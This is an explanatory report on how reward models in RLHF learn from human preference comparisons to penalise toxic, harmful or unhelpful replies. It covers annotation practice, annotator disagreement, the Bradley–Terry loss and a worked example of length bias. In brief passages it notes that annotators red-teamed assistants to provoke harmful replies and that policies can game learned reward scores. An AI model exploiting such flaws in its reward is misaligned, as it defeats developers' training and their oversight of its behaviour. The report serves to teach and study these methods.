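# How a reward model learns to penalise toxic or unhelpful outputs from human preference labels

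## What a reward model is and what it is for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how strongly people would prefer that response to others. Developers train it on records of people choosing between AI-written responses. They then use its scores to train a language model to produce more of the kind of responses people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model penalises an output by giving it a low score. It has to learn from people's choices to give insulting or useless replies low scores, because engineers don't write rules for penalising them.

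Take a user who pastes in a short Python program and asks why it fails. Reply A reads, "You left out the colon at the end of line 3." Reply B reads, "Maybe leave programming to people with a working brain." B abuses the user and also leaves the program broken. Almost anyone comparing the two will pick A. A reward model that has learned from many such choices should score A higher, say 1.8 against −2.5, even if neither reply appeared in its training data. (The figures are invented and have no unit; only the gap between two scores for the same prompt carries meaning.)

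The words toxic, harmful and unhelpful overlap in meaning, but they are not synonyms. A *toxic* reply is insulting, hateful or abusive in its wording, as B is. A *harmful* reply could hurt someone, either through its wording or through what it helps a reader do. A polite, well-organised plan for robbing a bank is harmful but not toxic. An *unhelpful* reply does not help solve the user's problem. If the user's code is missing a colon, "Programs can fail for many reasons, so do check your code carefully" is polite and safe but does not help them find the error.

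These definitions stay close to the ones researchers have given to annotators, the people who judge responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) defined toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Their instructions described harmless outputs more broadly, as ones that cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property or the environment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited annotators to provoke two kinds of harmful response, toxic language and help with harmful goals such as a bank robbery.

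### Why people cannot supply every score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This takes a great many rounds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human rewards "prohibitively expensive" for systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They had people compare examples of the system's behaviour, drawn from less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. They then trained a network to predict those people's judgements and used it to score the rest.

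The numbers for text are similar. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Their dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, and collecting the training data took annotators thousands of hours. A single training run produced a million summaries, each of which needed a reward. Judging those summaries in pairs would have required half a million human comparisons, nearly eight times the number in the dataset. Training would also have had to pause while people judged each batch.

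A fixed formula would be fast enough but would track human judgement poorly. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only learned to imitate human examples. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, while the reward models still reached 62%. The obvious formula for detecting insults is a list of forbidden words, but reply B would get past most such lists because every word in it is ordinary.

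### From comparisons to a trained policy

The first of three stages is collecting comparisons. A language model writes two or more responses to one prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the running example, A is chosen and B is rejected. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some tasks. People can also recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because every two responses in a ranking form a pair, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six.

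The next step is to train the reward model, a network that scores responses. For each pair, the network scores both responses, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss function depends only on the difference between the two scores. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the network can score replies that no annotator has seen.

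In the third stage, the reward model replaces the annotators. The *policy*, the language model that developers want to improve, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the finished response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, then changes the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the policy answers a new question about a broken spreadsheet formula in the manner of B, the low score makes that sort of reply less likely, even though no person read it. The policy receives only the score, never the preference pairs, so it can learn to exploit any flaw in the score.

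Published accounts divide the work into different steps. For Ouyang and colleagues, the first step is to have annotators write example answers and train the language model to imitate them, and the second is to collect comparisons and train the reward model. Bai and colleagues left out the imitation step and repeated the rest of the cycle, retraining the reward model and the policy roughly every week for about five weeks on comparisons that included output from their latest policies.

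### A language model with a different last layer

Most reward models begin life as language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each token a long list of numbers known as its hidden state. The output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. To make a reward model, developers remove that output layer and attach a *scalar head*, which turns the hidden state into one number:

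r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last token of the combined text, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents this as the default design. The head uses the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so each hidden state can draw only on the text up to that point. In reply B, the hidden state at the word "Maybe" cannot reflect the insult that follows, but the hidden state at the last token can reflect the question, the insult and the absence of any fix.

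The head is a very small part of the network. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head needs only about that many weights. These start at random values, which makes the untrained score noise, but the rest of the network starts from a model that can already summarise posts. With this starting point, tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough, because the reward model mostly has to learn which of the features the network already detects should count for or against a response. It does not have to learn English, Python or what abuse looks like from the preference pairs.

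*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for reward models, with larger models generally performing better on new text. At any size, the model produces a score in one pass through the network. The reward model need not be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

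Bai and colleagues call this kind of network a "preference model". Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which estimate at each token whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. Both learn from correctness labels, whereas the reward models in this report learn from preference pairs and score whole responses.

### Where the method came from

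Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari video games. Their annotators watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. From about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

Stiennon and colleagues built on 2019 work by Ziegler and others that had applied the idea to text. Annotators preferred summaries from the Stiennon team's 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

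Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, using about 40 contractors as annotators. They called the result InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Later that year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and for harm.

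### Other uses of the score

The score is useful even without retraining the language model through reinforcement learning. A developer can have the model write several replies to the same prompt, score them all and keep the best. This is called best-of-N or rejection sampling. If one of sixteen replies to the code question resembles A and the rest resemble B, the user sees only the one that resembles A. Bai and colleagues most often used sixteen samples when they gathered further comparisons this way. The drawback is extra computation, because the model must write all the replies to show the user one.

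Reward model scores can also help developers choose between versions of a model. Ouyang and colleagues used them to select their imitation-trained models because they found that the scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure, error on held-out text.

A reward model can also filter data by scoring responses and discarding those below some threshold. Stiennon and colleagues instead dropped human-written summaries outside a set range of lengths, and later used the reward model to check that decision. The discarded summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 1.6 to 1 against them in a comparison.

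### Reward models beside tests and AI judges

Learned preferences are no longer the only common source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. When a program can check an answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem, the result can serve as the reward. For more open-ended work, developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and an AI judge assesses the response against each one. Training on such tasks is now a standard stage of language model development, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026).

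For the code question, a test can check whether the repaired program runs, but not whether the reply insults the user. Preference-based rewards are still used for qualities like that. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon. Its reinforcement learning starts with checkable rewards for reasoning and coding and ends with RLHF, to shape open-ended quality "where no hard verifier exists". They put RLHF last because they consider the preference reward the easiest to game. This final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended replies, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also uses RLHF as a separate stage after training on verifiable rewards.

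*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) more directly compares training with a reward model to training with checkable answers. Both improved mathematics by similar margins, raising scores on the MATH500 test from 71.6 to between 77.6 and 81.0 across all runs. The difference was far larger for open-ended quality. On Arena-Hard, adjusted for length and formatting, a run that used chat prompts and a reward model scored 77.0, while one that used maths problems and checkable answers scored 62.8. Because those two runs also used different prompts, the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reward model.

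*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that human annotation is expensive and that policies tend to game learned reward models. They instead train a model on rubrics that change over time, and people preferred its creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time. They acknowledge that policies can also game ordinary rubric judges.

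Some developers still use human preferences but have replaced the scalar head. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text, on the grounds that such models generalise better than scalar ones and are harder to game. Lambert, however, reports that generative reward models tend to score below existing ones on benchmarks. Both claims may be true, since being accurate on a fixed test set is different from staying reliable when a policy is trained against the model. NVIDIA still trained its generative model partly on human preference data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes the same approach with a 235-billion-parameter judge.

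The older scalar design remains common in open research. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 such models on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They report that, as of October 2026, that dataset had over 28,000 downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and developers had used it to train more than 501 publicly available reward models.

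## What annotators are asked to judge and what their labels contain

Each label in a reward model's training data records one person's answer to one question. Bai and colleagues collected the HH-RLHF dataset ("HH" stands for helpful and harmless) by asking annotators two questions, and for one of them, annotators had to pick the worse reply.

### Two tasks in one interface

Annotators held open-ended text conversations with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each of the model's turns, the annotator saw two replies, either from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one. The conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

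In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with anything that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In one of the worked examples in their instructions, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An exact fare is a "terrible response" because the model has no access to prices, while a rough estimate with that caveat is a good one. Bai and colleagues also told annotators that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Anyone following these instructions would mark reply B down for the insult as well as the missing fix, so even helpfulness labels can train a reward model to penalise rudeness. The labels are less reliable on honesty, because annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

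The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures. Annotators tried to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, and at each turn they picked the more harmful reply. Suppose an annotator asks for a put-down to use on a beginner who forgot a colon. One reply declines and the other is reply B. The annotator picks B, and the conversation continues from there. In the training data the label is reversed, so B becomes the rejected reply and the refusal becomes the chosen one.

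In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for this design. Showing two replies per turn doubles the attacker's chances of catching the model misbehaving. The attacker's choices also produce preference pairs, which the researchers used to train a reward model for harmlessness. The drawback is that red-team conversations get worse as they go on, while helpfulness conversations get better. Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have annotators steer towards the better reply.

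The interface also let annotators rate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A moderate preference for clearer wording therefore counted as much as a strong objection to an insult.

The first batch, the base set, holds 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later batches, which used replies from improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team ones. Nearly all of the dataset's information about harm therefore comes from the earliest model's replies.

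Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined so that annotators would use their own intuitions. They hoped that varied data from many people would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked set. The closest they came to a definition was a list of suggestions for experienced annotators. They suggested tricking the model into explaining how to get away with a bank robbery, asking it why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, and treating confident factual errors as harmful. The same label can therefore refer to an insult, a plan for a crime or a factual error.

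### Why someone has to provoke the insults

If both replies to the code question are polite, the annotator's choice may reflect accuracy, length or tone, but it contains no information about insults, and collecting more such pairs would not add any. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the properties that differ between the two replies in a dataset's pairs its "measurable preferences". An assistant that already behaves fairly well will seldom answer a beginner the way B does. Ordinary conversations therefore yield few pairs that contrast an insult with a civil reply, but red-teaming produces them.

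Movva and colleagues studied how the replies in each pair differ. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one reply's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such data down into a small number of recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They did this separately for seven datasets. Annotators for two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM replies came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with topics such as abortion. The Community Alignment replies came from a single model prompted to write four replies with diverse values, and they differed in content, such as practical steps versus advice about mindset. The method of generating replies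 therefore determined what a reward model could learn from the labels.

In about 9% of HH-RLHF's pairs, one reply complies with a violent or illegal request more than the other does, which is the contrast that red-teaming was meant to produce. Complying lowers a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, after adjustment for length.

Provoking a model often yields two bad replies. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted by hand about 4,200 of the 42,000 red-team conversations that end in a "chosen" reply. Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced a string of symbols, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had chosen them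 because the alternative was worse.

These figures depend on the researchers' own categories. The labels can still be correct, since annotators only had to say which of two replies was worse, but what a reward model can learn from them is limited. A pair of harmful replies can teach it that one harm is worse than another without giving it an example of a good answer. A pair in which annotators prefer gibberish to an insult correctly teaches it that gibberish is better, but a developer would not want a policy to aim for gibberish.

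Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the attacks into ten topics, including racist language, theft, violence, drugs and harmful pranks. One group was not really adversarial and included questions such as whether time flows only forward. Every comparison has the same weight, so a question about alphabet soup counts as much towards the meaning of "harmless" as a question about a violent crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, while the reverse is true of "American", "old" and "young".

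### How toxic the rejected replies are

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, ran a sample of HH-RLHF through Detoxify, a program that rates the toxicity of text. Almost all replies scored close to zero, whether chosen or rejected, but rejected replies reached high scores more often. Low scores are to be expected overall, since nearly three quarters of the data comes from the helpfulness task and a reply can be harmful without being toxic.

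Two pairs from the dataset show this. In one, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness to calm down, and the rejected one is glad that the user is "enjoying your alcohol intake". Neither reply contains abusive words. In the other pair, a user wants a prank to play on a "nerd" at school. The rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog faeces, and the chosen one suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone. Someone judged humiliation to be worse than theft, but the label doesn't record why.

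Toxic wording still helps to predict the labels. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models an explicit toxicity score as an extra input and measured ROC-AUC, which shows how well a model's scores separate chosen replies from rejected ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their best model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.80, the largest gain from any of the four properties they tried. That is a big improvement given that the toxicity score is near zero for almost every reply. With all four properties added, including length and similarity to the prompt, ROC-AUC reached 0.84. Oprea and Bâra suggest that weak signals become useful when combined with each other and with the text, but their experiments do not isolate that effect.

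### When people vote for the toxic reply

The labels in HH-RLHF penalise harm because the instructions directed annotators' attention to it. Other datasets record what people prefer when they aren't asked to consider harm. LMArena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Movva and colleagues found that, in LMArena's data, refusing the user's request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. When they read the pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found that replies that had correctly refused toxic requests lost to replies that often contained unsafe content. Avoiding sexual roleplay or description lowered the chance of winning by a further 14 points.

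These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that refusing caused the losses. A reward model will learn the correlation whether or not it is causal. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and a mixture of LMArena and HH-RLHF would contain opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests.

Movva and colleagues tested how much these votes matter by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs in which the feature was strongest, then training a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the result. With the original votes, the model picked the right reply on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing would score 25%. It had learned to prefer unsafe replies. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects such as mathematics did not measurably change. A small set of labels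 can therefore determine whether a reward model penalises or rewards unsafe replies. The model trained on the reversed labels still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and its improvement came from replacing the voters' judgement with the researchers'.

Ordinary conversations show a weaker version of the same tendency. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' feedback to models, such as "great job" or a complaint, in two large collections of chats. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were about equally common whether the user praised the model, complained or did neither. Treating praise as a label would still reward some replies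 that an annotator in a red-team task would reject.

### How far people agree, with others and with themselves

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects, but suspected that the sample was unusually hard because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because learning from many people's labels averages out individual quirks.

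Low agreement can reflect difficult topics rather than careless work. Bai and colleagues tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that people who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better reply was harder to identify.

Annotators found it no easier to agree on whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 red-team conversations and rate, from 0 to 4, how successfully the attacker had got the assistant to say something bad. They measured agreement among the reviewers and the attacker with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.32, and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure.

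Annotators can also rate the same exchange differently at different times. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. One annotator in PRISM saw the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion on the matter, and another 32% to preferences that people had formed on the spot and would form differently on another day. For example, the same person can find an even-handed answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model balanced at one moment and evasive at the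 next.

To study judgements of harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the errors did not cancel out.

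This result concerns single ratings of prompts, so it is a reason for caution about preference pairs but doesn't measure them. Choosing between two replies is often easier, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one reply is clearly better, as A is. Part of the 13-point gap could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, in response to the objection that people were not paying attention. They leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

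### Who the annotators are

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States, and early on about 20 of them produced some 80% of the data. The researchers kept workers based on the quality and variety of their writing, expecting that good writers would also be good judges. The red team was larger, with 324 people, but Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. Among red team members who answered a survey, 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population.

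People judge toxicity differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) cites research finding that people's gender, race and politics affect how likely they are to notice harmful speech or racism. In its own studies, US participants rated anti-Black language, African American English and vulgar words separately, since a person may object to one and not to the others. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compares how African American and LGBTQ raters judged online comments for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

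The direction of such effects varies between studies. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that people with more exposure to online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Traits also affected ratings in combination, so no single trait explains the differences. But earlier research on Wikipedia comments, described in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men. Rating a rude comment and rating a dangerous prompt are different tasks, so a gender correction taken from one could make the ratings for the other worse.

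Many researchers reply that such disagreement reflects different values, which averaging would erase. The evidence partly supports this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were, so group differences in harm ratings are hard to dismiss as one group's carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and traced most cases to vague tasks or to tastes in style. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bullet points although most prefer bullet points, and neither preference is mistaken.

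Other disagreements come from misunderstanding the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers modelled each person's labels separately and found that some had judged the whole conversation when they should have judged only the final reply. A polite answer to an abusive user would then count as unsafe. Others understood the task but applied a stricter standard, marking a reply unsafe if it changed the subject without refusing outright.

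The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. Clearer instructions can correct a misreading, and asking the same person twice can reveal an answer that didn't reflect a real opinion. If annotators still disagree after that, a developer has to decide whose standard the reward model should learn, or train it to represent more than one. The usual training method does neither explicitly, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models fail to account for divergence between annotators.

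## How comparisons are turned into a score

A label records which of two replies a person preferred, but not a score for either. Developers assume that the chance of people preferring one reply over the other depends on the two replies' scores. They then train the reward model to give scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### The Bradley–Terry rule

The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 to rank competitors from paired contests. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A competitor of strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating one of strength 1.

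A reward model's score is the natural logarithm of this strength, so it can take any value, positive or negative. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, works through the algebra. With scores r_A and r_B, the probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a score difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

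In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the rule assumes every reply has a fixed true value, and each annotator perceives it with some personal bias. If the difference between an annotator's biases towards the two replies follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the share of annotators who pick A will match the formula. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a slightly different rule, the Thurstone model. The logistic version is mathematically more convenient and tends to fit data better.

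Because each reply has a single score, the rule cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert says in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that human preferences can be circular when the choice is complex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley–Terry model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process". The approximation does little harm when the choice is as easy as the one between the missing colon and the insult.

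A harder problem is that each reply appears in so few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each reply is compared only once, which isn't enough to estimate its strength. A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text, so similar replies get similar scores, and a vote against one reply is also evidence against others like it.

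### The loss, and how hard each pair pushes

The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit a label. For one preference pair it is

loss = −ln σ(m)

where m is the margin, the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Minimising its average over the dataset is the same as maximising the probability of all the labels together.

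Suppose that early in training the network scores reply A at 0.2 and reply B at 0.5. The margin is −0.3, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is σ(−0.3) = 0.43, and the loss is 0.85. The annotator chose A, so training should raise A's score and lower B's. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change, is

gradient of loss = −(1 − σ(m)) × gradient of (r_chosen − r_rejected)

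The factor 1 − σ(m), the *push*, is the probability the network gave to the response the annotator rejected, here 0.57. If a training step could move each score directly by that amount, A's score would rise to 0.77 and B's would fall to −0.07. The predicted probability for A would then be 0.70 and the loss 0.36.

| Margin | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
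| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Training changes the network most on pairs that it confidently ranks wrongly, and hardly at all on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores never exceeds 1 in size. Among pairs the network already ranks correctly, the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes this claim without that restriction.

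Training treats an annotator's mistake as if it were the network's. If the network scores A three points above B and an annotator clicks on B by accident, the margin for that pair is −3, and the push is 0.95 in the wrong direction. A correct label on the same pair would push by only 0.05, so it takes about twenty correct labels to offset the error.

### What the size of a margin means

This balance between opposing labels determines how large a margin becomes. Suppose that many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefers A. Those people push the margin up with a total force of p × (1 − σ(m)), and the rest push it down with (1 − p) × σ(m). The two forces are equal when σ(m) = p, which gives

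best margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 95% of annotators prefer A, the best margin is 2.94. If 63% do, it is 0.53, and if 50% do, it is 0. Bai and colleagues measured roughly 63% agreement between themselves and their crowdworkers.

A margin therefore measures how consistently people prefer one reply, not how much better they think it is. If 95% of annotators slightly prefer the tidier of two correct answers, the margin is 2.94. If 63% reject a reply because they think it could get someone killed, and the others see no danger, the margin is 0.53. Harms that annotators disagree about get a weak penalty however serious they are, while insults get a strong one because most people object to them. Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the reward for their policy, but wrote that there is "no good reason" to do so apart from precedent and simplicity. They expected that penalising bad behaviour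 more strongly might improve a policy's worst outputs.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so nobody knows p for any pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating p for a single pair, with a 10% margin of error and 95% confidence, can take up to 97 annotations, a cost they considered unacceptable. A network can still approximate p by averaging over similar pairs. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs that contrast a civil answer with an insult, and annotators chose the civil answer in 950 of them, the network can fit all 1,000 reasonably well with margins near 2.94.

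This averaging fails if the network can memorise individual pairs. A pair with only one label then counts as unanimous, and the formula gives no finite margin for unanimous labels, since the best margin grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The training push to widen the margin shrinks but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing until training stops or something else limits it.

Lambert reports that developers most commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and Bai and colleagues typically did the same. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that a second pass drastically increased the loss on held-out pairs.

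Developers can also change the loss. Label smoothing treats each label as less than certain. If every label is treated as 95% certain, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.94, so training doesn't push margins beyond that. Developers can instead add a penalty on large scores. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, tested both methods on a 2-billion-parameter model using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two replies. Label smoothing lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.0%, while the penalty left it almost unchanged at 72.2%. Keeping margins small can make predicted probabilities more realistic without improving the ranking.

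Lin and colleagues tried to choose better data instead. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, then kept the pairs whose two responses had the largest difference in score. To test whether larger differences go with more consistent judgments, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it agreed with 83% of the original labels. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it agreed with fewer than half of the labels. Reward models trained on the filtered data led to better policies, although GPT-4 judged those too. Filtering this way also removes pairs of similar quality, and some of those contain the fine distinctions that a reward model most needs to learn.

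### From one pair to new weights

Training changes the reward model's weights rather than individual scores, so each label also changes the scores of replies outside the labelled pair. For example, a simple reward model might use only three features: whether the reply contains an insult (1 or 0), whether it gives the fix (1 or 0), and its length on an arbitrary scale. The score is the weighted sum of these features. Suppose reply A also includes the corrected line of code, which makes it longer than B. Then A is (0, 1, 0.8) and B is (1, 0, 0.3).

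All three weights start at zero, so both replies score 0, the margin is 0 and the push is 0.5. The gradient of the margin is A's features minus B's, which is (−1, 1, 0.5). With a learning rate of 1, the step adds 0.5 times that difference to the weights, which become (−0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The model now penalises insults and rewards fixes, but it also rewards length, only because the better reply was longer.

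| Reply | Insult | Gives the fix | Length | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the missing colon | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| B, the insult | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.425 |
| A differently worded insult | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.30 |
| A short correct reply | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A long, polite, useless reply | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

The penalty carries over to an insult that the model has never seen, because the weight belongs to the feature and not to the words of reply B. The reward for length carries over in the same way. A long, polite, useless reply now scores 0.75 and beats a short correct one at 0.55, although no annotator has ever preferred such a reply. (Researchers have measured this kind of length bias in real reward models.)

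The single pair also leaves it unclear why B lost. An insulting reply with the fix, (1, 1, 0.8), and a polite reply of the same length without it, (0, 0, 0.8), both score 0.2. To learn which fault matters more, the model needs pairs that differ in one feature at a time, or enough varied pairs for the differences to average out. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected reply is obviously bad, the model may learn only crude preferences about refusal or format, and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

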